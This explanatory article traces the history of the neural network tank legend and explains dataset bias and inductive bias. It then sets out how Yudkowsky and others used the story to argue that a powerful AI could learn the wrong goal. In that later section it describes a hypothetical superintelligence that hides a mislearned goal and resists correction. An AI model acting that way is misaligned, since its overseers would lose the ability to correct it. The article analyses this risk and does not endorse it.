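# The neural network tank story in AI risk writing, and the documented cases that took its place

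## The tank story and what it is said to show

The neural network tank story is a cautionary tale from machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their rules from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. In the story, the US Army wants a system that detects tanks in photographs, but the system it gets has learned to detect something about the weather instead. Almost everyone in the neural network field had heard some form of the story by 2008, when Defense One published *Neural nets find niche*.

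Readers of essays on AI risk know the tank story mainly through the version in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. In it, researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on 50 of each kind until it classified them all correctly, and it then classified the other 100 correctly too. They delivered the system to the Pentagon, which soon returned it because the network did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

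No one has found a source for any of this, and Yudkowsky wrote that the parable "might or might not be fact". Writers on AI risk still used it to illustrate how a trained system can learn a concept its makers did not intend. Other evidence for that worry came later from staged experiments, failures in real models, lists of systems that gamed their objectives, and tests that measure how often models do so.

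Whatever its origin, the story describes a definite kind of fault, and one can work out exactly how it arises.

### What the researchers did right

The method in the story is supervised learning. People label a set of examples, here as "tank" or "no tank", and a training procedure fits a model to them so that it can label new ones. In a neural network, the procedure adjusts many internal values, called weights, until the outputs match the labels.

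Correct answers on the training examples are weak evidence that the network can classify new photographs. Yudkowsky points out that it might have stored 100 special cases, one answer per photograph, and learned nothing that applies to the next one. This would be an extreme case of overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely that the model fails on new examples from the same source. Researchers usually guard against overfitting with a held-out test set, which consists of labeled examples that they keep out of training and use only to check the result. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the division into training and test data as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

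The researchers in the story properly tested their network on 100 photographs that they had not used in training, and it labeled all of them correctly. A network that had merely memorized its training photographs would have had to guess, with a chance of 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, of getting all 100 right at even odds. Even a network that was right 97% of the time would label all 100 correctly only about once in twenty tries. So the researchers had good grounds to think their network would label at least 97% of such photographs correctly.

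The word "such" matters because the calculation holds only if the new photographs come from the same process as the old ones, each drawn independently of the others. Statisticians call this the IID ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. It is a strong assumption, as explained in *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, but without some assumption of this kind, a score on one set of examples gives no reason to expect anything about another.

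### A rule that measures only brightness

Suppose training produced a rule that outputs "tank" whenever a photograph's average pixel brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), is below 125, and "no tank" otherwise. Suppose also that each cloudy photograph averages between 70 and 110 and each sunny one between 140 and 190. In the training set, every tank was photographed under cloud and every empty forest in sunshine, so the rule labels all 50 photographs of each kind correctly. The held-out photographs come from the same cloudy and sunny days, so the rule also labels all 100 of those correctly, although nothing in it relates to tanks.

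The Pentagon then takes 100 new photographs, half of them with tanks, and this time the weather is unrelated to whether a tank is present. Suppose half of each group are cloudy.

| New photographs | Number | Output of the rule | Number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, cloudy | 25 | tank | 25 |
| Tank, sunny | 25 | no tank | 0 |
| Forest, cloudy | 25 | tank | 0 |
| Forest, sunny | 25 | no tank | 25 |

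The score is 50 out of 100 for any mix of weather, as long as there are equal numbers of tank and forest photographs and the same fraction of each is cloudy. If that fraction is *c*, the rule is right on *c* of the tanks and 1 − *c* of the forests, so its accuracy is ½(*c* + 1 − *c*) = ½. If all the Pentagon's photographs had been cloudy, the rule would have output "tank" for every one and still have been right half the time.

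The accuracy of a rule that labels cloudy photographs as tanks and sunny ones as forest depends on how closely weather and tanks go together. Let *q* be the share of tank photographs that are cloudy, and suppose the same share of forest photographs are sunny. The rule's accuracy is then *q*. In the researchers' collection *q* was 1, and in the Pentagon's it was about ½. If every tank photograph were sunny and every forest photograph cloudy, *q* would be 0 and the rule would get every photograph wrong. The held-out test measured *q* in the researchers' own collection. Neither half of that collection included a sunny tank or a cloudy forest, so the rule was certain to get every test photograph right.

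Brightness in this example is a spurious feature, meaning a property that correlates with the right label in the collected data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part must carry information about the label that the core part lacks, but in use it must carry none. Brightness meets this definition only because the tanks are camouflaged, so their visible shapes don't always reveal them. If the shapes always determined the label, brightness would add no information even in training. The broader definition is more useful here because a network could still rely on brightness in that case.

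A rule that detected tanks would have scored just as well, but training can arrive at the wrong rule. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a small example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but fell to random guessing once the stars and moons could appear elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on pictures made the same way can distinguish between them.

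When several rules fit the same examples, the learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to learn one rather than another. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut.

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, describes a case outside the toy setting that is close to the month of overcast. In one collection of Urdu news, the fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. A language model trained on four fifths of that collection scored 0.929 on the remaining fifth, where 1 is perfect. Haroon then trained a model on the whole collection and tested it on a second one, in which both kinds of article average 160 to 170 words. The model labeled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake, though only half of them were. The paper reports a score of 0.005 for this test, which is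 too low for the measure it names. Labeling every article fake in a balanced collection would get half of them right and score about 0.33 on that measure. Haroon attributes the failure to article length, which is the most likely explanation, although the two collections also differ in their topics.

### Why this is dataset bias and not overfitting

The network in the story failed because of dataset bias, a pattern in the collected data that does not hold where the model will be used. It passed its held-out test because the test set had the same pattern as the training set. Overfitting would have shown up on that test. Dataset bias is in the collected data itself, but it is easily confused with distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it is used on. The network would have worked in use if tanks had appeared only under cloud and empty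 forests only in sunshine.

People who tell the story often confuse spurious correlation with overfitting. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation of the story's history, notes that in some versions the network already fails on the held-out photographs, which would make it a case of overfitting. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, uses the tanks to introduce spurious correlations, then warns that complex models can "overfit" them. It suggests regularization and data augmentation as remedies.

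The distinction between overfitting and dataset bias matters because the remedies differ. Regularization usually means a penalty that pushes training toward simpler rules, which helps against memorization. But the brightness rule has only one adjustable number, so a penalty on complexity would, if anything, favor it over a real tank detector. Augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples. Randomly brightening and darkening the photographs, which Branwen describes as common practice in image work, would have helped by breaking the link between brightness and label. It would have helped much less if the network had been relying on shadows. Collecting ten thousand more photographs from the same days would have cured any overfitting but left the bias unchanged.

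A statistical method can also correct for some kinds of shift, but it fails here. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains the method, which weights each training example by its probability in use divided by its probability in the collected data, so that underrepresented kinds of example count for more. This requires every kind of example that occurs in use to have had some chance of appearing in the collected data. Sunny photographs of tanks had no chance, so calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero, and someone would have to take such photographs to fix the problem.

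A more capable model does not solve the problem by itself either. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news whose real articles all came from a single news agency. Verma removed the agency's name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles, but a simple word-counting model still scored 0.98 on held-out articles because the difference in house style remained throughout the text. A larger neural model scored above 0.999. When Verma trained both models on some topics and tested them on others, the larger model lost 12.9 points of average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, and the simple model lost 5.2. On an independent collection of short political claims, both models did little better than chance at ranking false statements above true ones. Some of that last drop may come from the change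 from whole articles to single claims, but the test across topics did not involve that change.

### Possibility, frequency and importance

Someone who tells the tank story may be claiming that such a failure can happen, that it happens often, or that it will matter for powerful AI. Each claim needs different support.

The tank story is not needed to support the modest claim that a network can learn an irrelevant rule and still pass a sound held-out test. The arithmetic above shows that a rule with no connection to tanks can pass, and the stars and moons show that ordinary training sometimes arrives at such a rule. This possibility is enough for a teacher who wants students to look hard at where their data came from, and an openly fictional story could illustrate it just as well. Dive into Deep Learning uses the tank story to teach this lesson, though it tells the story as fact. It also describes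 a roadside detector for self-driving cars that trained on computer-generated scenes and learned the single texture the software used for every roadside.

Even if every detail were true, the tank story would describe one failure, with no count of the projects that went well, so it can't show how often such failures occur. Branwen complains that the legend teaches its hearers nothing about how common or serious dataset bias is, and thinks that in practice it is not especially common or serious, since people routinely apply image networks in new settings with considerable success. Geirhos and colleagues are less reassuring, and say that even large real-world datasets usually contain many opportunities for models to learn shortcuts. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a model may not learn an available shortcut, and a model that relies partly on one may lose a few points of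 accuracy in use but remain useful. Finding out how often serious failures occur would require examining many systems in the same way and counting the failures.

AI risk writers cared most about the claim of importance. Yudkowsky told the story in answer to Bill Hibbard, who had proposed training machines to recognize human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Arguing from a failed tank detector to a danger of that kind requires two further premises: that powerful systems would get their goals from examples in a similar way, and that the gap between the learned goal and the intended one would stay hidden until nobody could correct it. The story supplies neither. The customer finds the fault with new photographs, and the Army is left with a useless program.

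A post on the forum LessWrong, *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, quoted the story and asked whether there were well-known cases in which this kind of problem had caused serious damage. Neither a yes nor a no would settle how much the problem matters. A common fault wastes time and money if testers catch it before anyone relies on the system, while a rare one could do far more harm if it sat in the goals of a system that people could no longer switch off or retrain.

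## What searches for the story's source have found

Jeff Kaufman and Gwern Branwen each searched for the origin of the tank story, and neither found a first-hand report of the failure. Kaufman's blog post *Detecting Tanks* (2015) traced the story back to 1992. Branwen searched for more than five years and collected over twenty versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The searches did find two leads from the 1960s: a remark that a computer scientist remembered making at a talk, and a tank detector that its builders said worked.

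### From "legend" to fact

The earliest printed version that either of them found is in a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, and his brother Stuart. They call it "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications", using the term for the study of neural networks. They set it in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s. In their version, the army photographed the same woods with and without tanks. The network did well on pictures held back from training, but failed on further pictures from the same woods. The army had photographed the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

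Hubert Dreyfus told the story again that year in the book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, in nearly the same words. Kaufman noticed that the book omits the words "the legend of", so it presents the episode simply as one of connectionism's first applications. Neither text cites a source. The book revises one from 1972 that does not contain the story.

Some evidence places the story before 1992. Branwen found a similar story in an episode of the BBC series *The Machine That Changed the World*, broadcast on 8 November 1991. One person remembers hearing it from a lecturer on a master's course in 1990, and another remembers a 1984 version with pigeons in place of the neural network. Both wrote down these memories decades later.

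The computer scientist Fernando Pereira told the story in the RISKS Forum Digest (1994), an online digest about the hazards of computing, during a discussion headed "Neural redlining". His version involves an unnamed defense contractor and a network that had learned the average intensity of the images. He called the story "possibly apocryphal" and asked whether anyone knew if it had happened, but Branwen's collection contains no answer.

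The same year, Royston Goodacre and two colleagues used the story in a tutorial on neural networks for chemical analysis, to warn readers about unrepresentative training data. Their source was the BBC program *Horizon*, which they said had discussed the case "some time ago". They may have meant the 1991 series or a different broadcast. A textbook published in 2000 repeated their account almost word for word.

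Fraser (1998) put a much fuller version on the web. In it, the Pentagon of the 1980s wants to fit its tanks with cameras and a computer that warns the crew of hidden threats. The rest of the plot matches the version Yudkowsky told ten years later, including the 200 photographs. In Fraser's telling, the researchers lock the held-out half in a vault, and a suspicious Pentagon commissions the new pictures. Fraser added that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrated how hard neural networks are to understand.

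Five years later, Linda Null and Julia Lobur wrote in a computer science textbook that the US military had carried out such a project. Their account has Fraser's 200 photographs, half of them withheld, the suspicious Pentagon and nearly the same closing joke about the proud owner of an expensive weather detector. They probably took it from Fraser or from a source the two accounts share, and left out the doubt about whether it happened, which Yudkowsky's 2008 version keeps.

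The weather also changed between tellings. The Dreyfuses, the chemists and a 1997 textbook by Vasant Dhar and Roger Stein put the tanks in sunshine and the empty scenes under cloud. Fraser, Null and Lobur, and Yudkowsky put the tanks under cloud. The change doesn't affect the lesson, but it is the sort of slip people make when they retell a story from memory.

### Versions that contradict one another

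Other details vary much more. Besides the Dreyfuses and Fraser, the table below includes a 2002 lecture at Rice University, an essay by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2006), Gordon Rugg's introduction to statistics (2007) and Blay Whitby's beginner's guide to AI (2012). Branwen quotes all of them.

| Version | Who and when | What the network had to tell apart | What it had learned | How the fault came out |
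|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus | The army, early days of the perceptron | Woods with and without tanks | Shadows | New pictures of the same woods |
| Fraser | The Pentagon, 1980s | Trees with and without tanks | Color of the sky | New photographs that the Pentagon commissioned |
| Rice lecture | The US military, 1991 Gulf War | Friendly and enemy tanks | Clear, sunny pictures and fuzzy ones | Unmanned tanks shot at nothing or at everything |
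| Hayles | The army, no date | Real tanks and plywood cutouts | Clouds | A third set of pictures |
| Rugg | NATO researchers, no date | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Sunny Arizona and the gloomy steppe | A demonstration for the military |
| Whitby | A research team, no date | Scenes with and without tanks | Angle of the shadows, morning or afternoon | It found a tank that a sand dune hid completely |

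No single event could have happened in all these ways, but people garble true stories too, so the contradictions don't prove that nothing happened. Branwen compares the tank story to another piece of AI folklore, in which the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop expected a single graduate student to solve computer vision over a summer. In their actual proposal, the organizers asked for ten researchers for two months and hoped for a significant advance on one or more problems. That folklore is badly distorted, but it can be traced to a document, whereas the citations for the tank story stop at Dreyfus, a television program, or somebody who heard it in class.

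In an interview recorded in 2011, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told two stories about perceptrons. In the first, a friend in Italy had trained one to distinguish Bach's chorales from those by students at the local conservatory. Minsky looked through the scores and saw that the pages in one set had a single whole note in a bottom corner, where the other set usually had four quarter notes. He suggested that the perceptron was using this difference, and the friend checked the data and told him he was right.

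In Minsky's second story, a perceptron at "one of our research institutions" had learned to tell forest scenes with camouflaged tanks from scenes without them. A few hours later, the researchers discovered that they had developed the two rolls of film differently, which made one set of pictures slightly darker. The perceptron was measuring the total light.

Minsky's account of the chorales is better evidence than his account of the tanks, since he described something he saw and did himself. Even so, he was speaking decades later and gave no name or publication that would let anyone check it. He claimed no direct knowledge of the tanks, and his version of that story doesn't mention the weather. One former listener recalls him telling some form of it in classes at MIT around 1997 and adding that the results were classified.

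### Fredkin's remark

Edward Fredkin is the only person known to have claimed a part in the story's origin. In the early 1960s he ran a company in Los Angeles that worked on computer vision and related problems, often for military customers. On 26 February 2013 he wrote to Yudkowsky that the story "comes from me". He said that about half a century earlier he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where someone presented a paper on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. By his account, he said at the end that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

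Fredkin's email describes a suggestion but does not mention that anyone tested it or that the Army rejected the system. Branwen argues that Fredkin knew the small field of the time well, so he would have heard of any confirmation and would surely have mentioned it. This argument is reasonable, but an omission from a four-sentence anecdote is limited evidence.

His memory was also fifty years old by then, and the story had been in print for twenty of those years. His account is slightly more credible because he puts the tanks in sunshine, as the oldest printed versions do, and so was not simply repeating Yudkowsky's version, which has them under cloud. He could still have picked up the detail from Dreyfus.

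If he remembered correctly, the pictures shown differed in brightness plainly enough for someone in the audience to notice. This does not show that the network used the difference. He mentions only one picture of each kind, and the speaker may have chosen that pair as an illustration from a larger, better-balanced set.

### The Philco tank detector

Kaufman had assumed that the episode could only have happened five to ten years before 1992, so he found it odd that the first people to print it already called it a legend. In 2017 a reader pointed him to a 1964 paper by Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall, engineers at the electronics company Philco. He learned that people had worked on tank detection in the early 1960s and withdrew his argument, because a thirty-year-old event could easily have become a legend by 1992.

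Nilsson (2010), who worked on neural networks in the 1960s and later wrote a history of AI, describes how the Philco system worked. The film came from a U-2 reconnaissance plane that photographed Army tank maneuvers at Fort Drum, New York. The system scanned a small section of a negative, which might contain an M-48 tank in a standard position, then enhanced the edges and produced an array of ones and zeros, 32 by 32 in the later systems. The engineers divided this array into 24 overlapping blocks of 8 by 8 and calculated a rule for each block to decide whether it showed part of a tank. An image's score was the number of blocks classified as showing part of a tank.

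They calculated the rules from 50 images with tanks and 50 without, then tested them on another 50 of each. In the test, every image with a tank scored at least 11 and every image without one scored at most 7, so any cutoff from 8 to 11 would have classified all 100 correctly.

Fraser's and Yudkowsky's versions both match the Philco experiment's numbers, with 100 photographs for training, 100 for testing, and a perfect result. None of the earlier versions that Branwen quotes gives any count. Fifty and a hundred are obvious numbers to pick, so the match may be a coincidence. Otherwise, someone who knew of the Philco experiment must have added its details to the story before 1998.

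Philco's engineers did not report the failure described in the story. In a foreword he wrote in 1991, Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough for the sponsoring Army agency to classify the final reports of the previously unclassified project. The agency then gave the money promised for the next stage to a group working on optical filters, which Kanal attributed to the appeal of the rival technology. He was describing his own work, and the loss of funding may mean that the agency was dissatisfied, but he gave no hint of an embarrassing test.

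The way the system prepared its images is stronger evidence. To bring out edges, the engineers used an operation called the Laplacian, which compares each point in an image with its neighbors. In its simplest form it adds up the brightness of the four neighboring points and subtracts four times the brightness of the point itself:

*L* = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* − 4*p*

If a point and three of its neighbors have brightness 100 and the fourth neighbor has 60, then *L* = 360 − 400 = −40. If the whole picture is 80 brighter, those values become 180 and 140, and *L* = 680 − 720 = −40 again, because the extra brightness is added four times and subtracted four times. The system then turned the *L* values into ones and zeros. It could not have distinguished two photographs of the same ground that differed only by a constant amount of brightness, because it would have received identical arrays from both.

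The Philco team chose the Laplacian partly for this reason. According to a company report that Branwen quotes and dates to 1962, it "eliminates absolute brightness scale".

The Laplacian preserves sharp edges, including those of shadows, so some signs of the weather remain. Direct sun also raises contrast, which makes the values of *L* larger, so more points might come out as ones with a fixed threshold. A system of this kind could not have learned average brightness, but it might have learned shadows, as in the Dreyfuses' version.

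The origin of the pictures counts against shadows as an explanation. Nilsson reports that the images without tanks looked like the others except for the missing tank, and the engineers appear to have cut both kinds from film of the same maneuvers. Branwen also judges that the lighting was similar throughout. Cloud is an unlikely explanation too, because a U-2 normally flies far above it, and a solid overcast would have hidden the tanks.

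### Branwen's reconstruction

Branwen combines the two leads into a history of the legend in seven steps. Some of it rests on documents and some is conjecture.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Kanal and Randall present their tank detector around 1960–1963, and Fredkin is in the audience. | They built and published it. Nothing shows that Fredkin heard them. |
| 2. Fredkin asks whether the network has learned brightness. | His 2013 email, which does not name the speaker. |
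| 3. Nobody can answer on the spot, and the question stays open. | Conjecture. |
| 4. Listeners repeat the remark until a possible flaw becomes an actual one. Philco's work is classified and then stops, so its engineers publish no rebuttal. | Kanal confirms that the Army classified the reports. The retelling is conjecture. |
| 5. The story spreads because nobody contradicts it. | The memories from 1984 and 1990 fit this, but do not lead back to Fredkin. |
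| 6. Tellers invent the missing details, such as how the researchers found out. | The versions do disagree. Nobody knows who added what. |
| 7. A version reaches Dreyfus, whose article and book fix it in print. | Both texts exist. How the story reached him is unknown. |

The first step matters most, and Nilsson's history contains evidence for and against it. According to his notes, Kanal and Randall published a paper on detecting targets in aerial photographs in the proceedings of WESCON, an electronics convention held in Los Angeles on 25–28 August 1964. The city matches, and 1964 is close enough to "about half a century" before 2013.

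But Fredkin remembered a "random net", which usually meant a network with randomly wired connections, and the Philco system did not have those. Kanal stressed that his team had set its weights by statistical calculation, not iterative training. Branwen wonders whether Fredkin's question prompted the engineers to reduce their images to ones and zeros. If he asked it at WESCON in 1964, it could not have, because they had described the Laplacian well before then.

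Fredkin may have heard someone else. The Stanford Research Institute in California built a series of neural networks called MINOS between 1958 and 1967, mostly with Army money. Nilsson, who joined that group in 1961, writes that its main task was to read symbols on military maps but that it also tried to recognize tanks in aerial photographs. The 1964 convention included several other papers on pattern recognition. If the speaker was not from Philco, the argument from the Laplacian does not apply to the network Fredkin criticized, and his suggestion might have been correct.

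### What closed records could still hide

Branwen concludes that the story probably never happened and that it is "definitely not real as usually told". This conclusion rests partly on a lack of evidence. If some other Army program had been the source, reports, spin-offs or declassified papers should have come to light after fifty years. Tanks also do not seem to have been a major concern of early neural network research.

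Many records from this period are missing or hard to find, so the story's absence from the available ones is limited evidence against it. Thomas Harley, who led the Philco project, told Nilsson in 2007 that most of the company's pattern recognition reports from the 1960s had never been public, and that the company had "vanished into thin air". Ford had closed the research laboratory by 1966 and told the group to wind up its projects.

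More research of this kind also took place than the published literature suggests. Murray (1961) described perceptron experiments on tasks basic to interpreting aerial photographs. A CIA file, the *Report on Perceptron*, concerns a March 1963 briefing on using such machines to recognize images, which representatives of the Army, Navy and Air Force attended. The intelligence agencies had good reason to be interested. O'Connor (2022) recounts from formerly classified documents that the center examining American spy photographs was hiring rapidly to keep up with the growing volume of film, and that its staff of nearly 400 would soon approach a thousand.

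One contractor did train a learning program to tell tanks from background scenery. Its report, *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), became public only in 2005, with the contractor's name blacked out. The engineers wanted to know whether the program would still recognize a target that had moved or turned in the picture, which is a different problem from the weather in the story. They got their images from the Army and the Air Force, and wrote that rating the quality of each one would have been ideal but was far beyond the scope of the program. Work done this way could easily have had the fault described in the story, although nothing shows that it did.

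"Probably never happened" is a fair verdict on the full story, which includes a delivery to the Pentagon, a failed test and embarrassed researchers. Those events would have had many witnesses, and none has come forward in some sixty years. Kaufman makes the same point, and adds that a story that lets its hearers feel cleverer than the experts deserves suspicion for that reason alone. Under an archived copy of *Detecting Tanks*, one reader wrote that a doctoral supervisor had seemed to know of the case more directly. Another reader asked where and when it happened, and the archived page shows no answer.

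Searches of books, papers and websites cannot rule out a more modest claim, that some network of the 1960s separated pictures with tanks from pictures without tanks by their brightness. Fredkin thought he was looking at an example. A small failure inside a laboratory would have had few witnesses and might have left only a line in a classified report, so "definitely" is too strong a word for the verdict on this version.

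Newer leads have not turned up a source. Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, checked a passage in a 2018 book by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. Sejnowski wrote that the vision researcher Takeo Kanade showed in his 1974 dissertation that his program could find a tank in one image but had great difficulty in others where the position and lighting were different. Liu found only face recognition in the dissertation and nothing about tanks in Kanade's list of publications. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI, lists "Image Classification of Battle Tanks" as Incident 29, and one of the three reports filed under it is *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*.

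## The story's place in AI risk essays and the argument built on it

Yudkowsky also looked for the story's source and didn't find one, but he still used the story to show how an attempt to build a safe AI might fail. In 2006 he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That June, in an email headed *Two draft papers* (2006), he asked readers of several mailing lists to check two book chapters for gross mistakes. One of them, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", was published in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008).

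### Technical failure in the 2008 chapter

The chapter is about what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose makers have given it motives that are good for people. He sorts failed attempts into two overlapping kinds. In a philosophical failure, the programmers aim at the wrong thing, so even success would help nobody. His example is an AI that imposes communism, or another political system its programmers favor, because they expected it to make people happy. In a technical failure, the code does not do what the programmers think it does.

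To illustrate technical failure, he quotes a 2001 article by Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard wanted intelligent machines to have "unconditional love for all humans" as their basic emotion. Programmers would first train a system to recognize human happiness, then hard-wire it into the machines to reward them when people are happy and penalize them when people are unhappy.

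Yudkowsky tells the tank story right after this quotation. He then asks whether a network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligent machine that got its values from this network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

In this scenario the fault stays hidden while the machine is weaker than its programmers, because at that stage it can produce smiles only by doing what people want. Once it is far more intelligent than they are and has its own nanotechnology, it can manufacture anything that its network classifies as a smile. People could then no longer count on correcting it, because a machine with the goal of making smiley faces would have reason to resist, and Yudkowsky thought that one smarter than a human would probably win.

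He expected readers to object that a machine that intelligent would know this was not what anyone meant. He answered that programmers do not give the AI its code to review and return if it is wrong, because "The code is the AI." The machine would correct their mistake only if they had already made it care about what they meant, which he considered a major technical problem.

In a footnote to the story, Yudkowsky warned that it "may be apocryphal; I could not find a first-hand report". He referred readers to two unsourced versions. One is Fraser's web page, which probably explains why Yudkowsky's plot follows Fraser's so closely. He added that failures of this type are a major practical concern for people who build and test neural networks, but gave no example or reference.

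### Later uses of the story

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute with Hibbard in *Magical Categories* (August 2008). He moved the doubt about the story from a footnote into the main text and made a larger claim for its lesson, writing that it illustrates one of the most fundamental problems in AI. He argued that if the training problems differ even slightly from the real ones, past success gives no statistical guarantee of future success.

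That is a little too strong, because statisticians can give guarantees for some kinds of distribution shift if they know how the two sets of problems differ. But nobody knows in advance how a world with superintelligent machines would differ from the one that supplied the training examples. Even so, the lack of a guarantee does not mean failure is likely.

Yudkowsky used the story a third time in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection that Eden, Moor and colleagues edited. His chapter repeats the 2006 material with few changes and keeps the footnote. In a commentary after the chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen recalled hearing this "apocryphal story" more than 25 years earlier and wrote that it "hardly enlightens". He thought that if its lesson was not to rely on backpropagation, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, it was hardly news. He also complained that Yudkowsky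 jumped straight to superhuman AI without explaining how it would come about, when the risks could differ greatly depending on whether it developed from, say, self-driving cars or military robots.

If Allen remembers correctly, the story was circulating by about 1987, which fits the other recollections from the 1980s. He was right that the story gives engineers little practical help. But Yudkowsky was warning against any plan to give a powerful machine its goals by training it on labeled examples, not against backpropagation in particular.

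The story appears again in the same collection, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* by Muehlhauser and Helm (2012). They considered proposals for machines to learn general ethical principles from particular cases. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested a similar approach in 1982, in which a machine would study discussions of ethics and examples of behavior people called ethical, then work out consistent theories from them. Muehlhauser and Helm thought this approach unsafe for a very powerful machine. Such a machine might generalize the wrong principle because of a coincidental pattern in both the training cases and the test cases, and it would create situations so new that no past case could prepare it for them.

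They quoted the Dreyfuses' version of the tank story as a "canonical example". Their quotation starts after the word "legend", and they did not warn that the episode might never have happened. The book therefore contains two versions of the story, theirs with the tanks in sunshine and another with the tanks under cloud and a footnote saying that it may be apocryphal.

Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that the design of a machine's goals must be explicit to be safe. In the quotation, the Dreyfuses drew a different lesson, that a network must share people's common-sense understanding of the world to generalize as they do. On their view, a machine with enough common sense might learn the right principle from examples.

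### The argument in five premises

The argument in the 2008 chapter and *Magical Categories* can be set out as follows:

1. Many concepts fit any finite set of labeled examples.
2. The learning method's inductive bias determines which of these concepts the system learns.
3. That concept may differ from the one people had in mind when they labeled the examples.
4. If the two concepts agree on every kind of case that comes up during development, no test on such cases can reveal the difference.
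5. A far more capable system will meet, or create, cases unlike any in its training.

The conclusion is that a system can appear throughout its development to have learned the right goal and then pursue a different one when people can no longer correct it.

In this argument, a concept is any rule that sorts objects into "yes" and "no". Suppose each photograph has just three attributes: whether it shows a tank, whether the day was cloudy, and whether it was morning. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of photograph. A concept can include or exclude each kind, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible concepts. With *n* yes-or-no attributes, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> kinds of object and 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup> concepts.

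Suppose the Army's researchers photographed tanks only under cloud and empty forest only in sunshine, but did both in the morning and in the afternoon. Their labels cover four of the eight kinds of photograph. The other four are sunny tanks and cloudy forests, each in the morning and the afternoon, and there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 ways to label them. So 16 of the 256 concepts still fit everything the network has been shown. Here are five of them:

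| Concept | Sunny tank, morning | Sunny tank, afternoon | Cloudy forest, morning | Cloudy forest, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cloudy | no | no | yes | yes |
| Tank or cloudy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tank and cloudy | no | no | no | no |
| Tank if morning, cloudy if afternoon | yes | no | no | yes |

Testing the network on more cloudy tanks and sunny forests would not rule out any of the 16 concepts. For each unlabeled kind of photo, such as sunny tanks in the morning, eight of the concepts include it and eight exclude it, so a learner with no preference among them would have to guess.

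If the learner prefers concepts that depend on a single attribute, only two of the 16 remain, "tank" and "cloudy". For the Army's purposes these are the best and the worst of the 16, since "tank" gets all four unlabeled kinds right and "cloudy" gets all four wrong. A preference for simple rules doesn't determine which of the two the learner picks, and with real photographs it might even favor "cloudy".

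### Why learning needs a bias

Yudkowsky worked through a similar count in an earlier essay, *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), using an example adapted from a machine learning textbook. A program has to learn which days are good for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and temperature, humidity and wind each have two possible values, which makes 24 kinds of day and 2<sup>24</sup> = 16,777,216 possible concepts of a good tennis day. A program that treated all these concepts as equally likely would have to see every kind of day before it could be sure which concept was right.

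The textbook program considers far fewer concepts. For each attribute, a rule can only require a particular value or ignore the attribute, as in "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind". This allows 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 rules, plus one that rejects every day. Adding water temperature as a fifth attribute gives 48 kinds of day but only 325 rules. If each example eliminates about half the remaining rules, nine examples should be enough, since 2<sup>9</sup> = 512. However, the program can never learn a rule such as "sunny or warm", which does not have the required form.

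This restriction is an inductive bias, and the program could not generalize without one. Yudkowsky described learning as "nearly all inductive bias" because a learner rules out far more concepts before it sees any data than it does afterward.

In *Magical Categories* he applied the same count to pictures. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each either black or white, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. The number of concepts is 2 raised to that number. The labels on the story's 100 training photographs would reduce the number of concepts by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, which makes almost no difference to a number that large.

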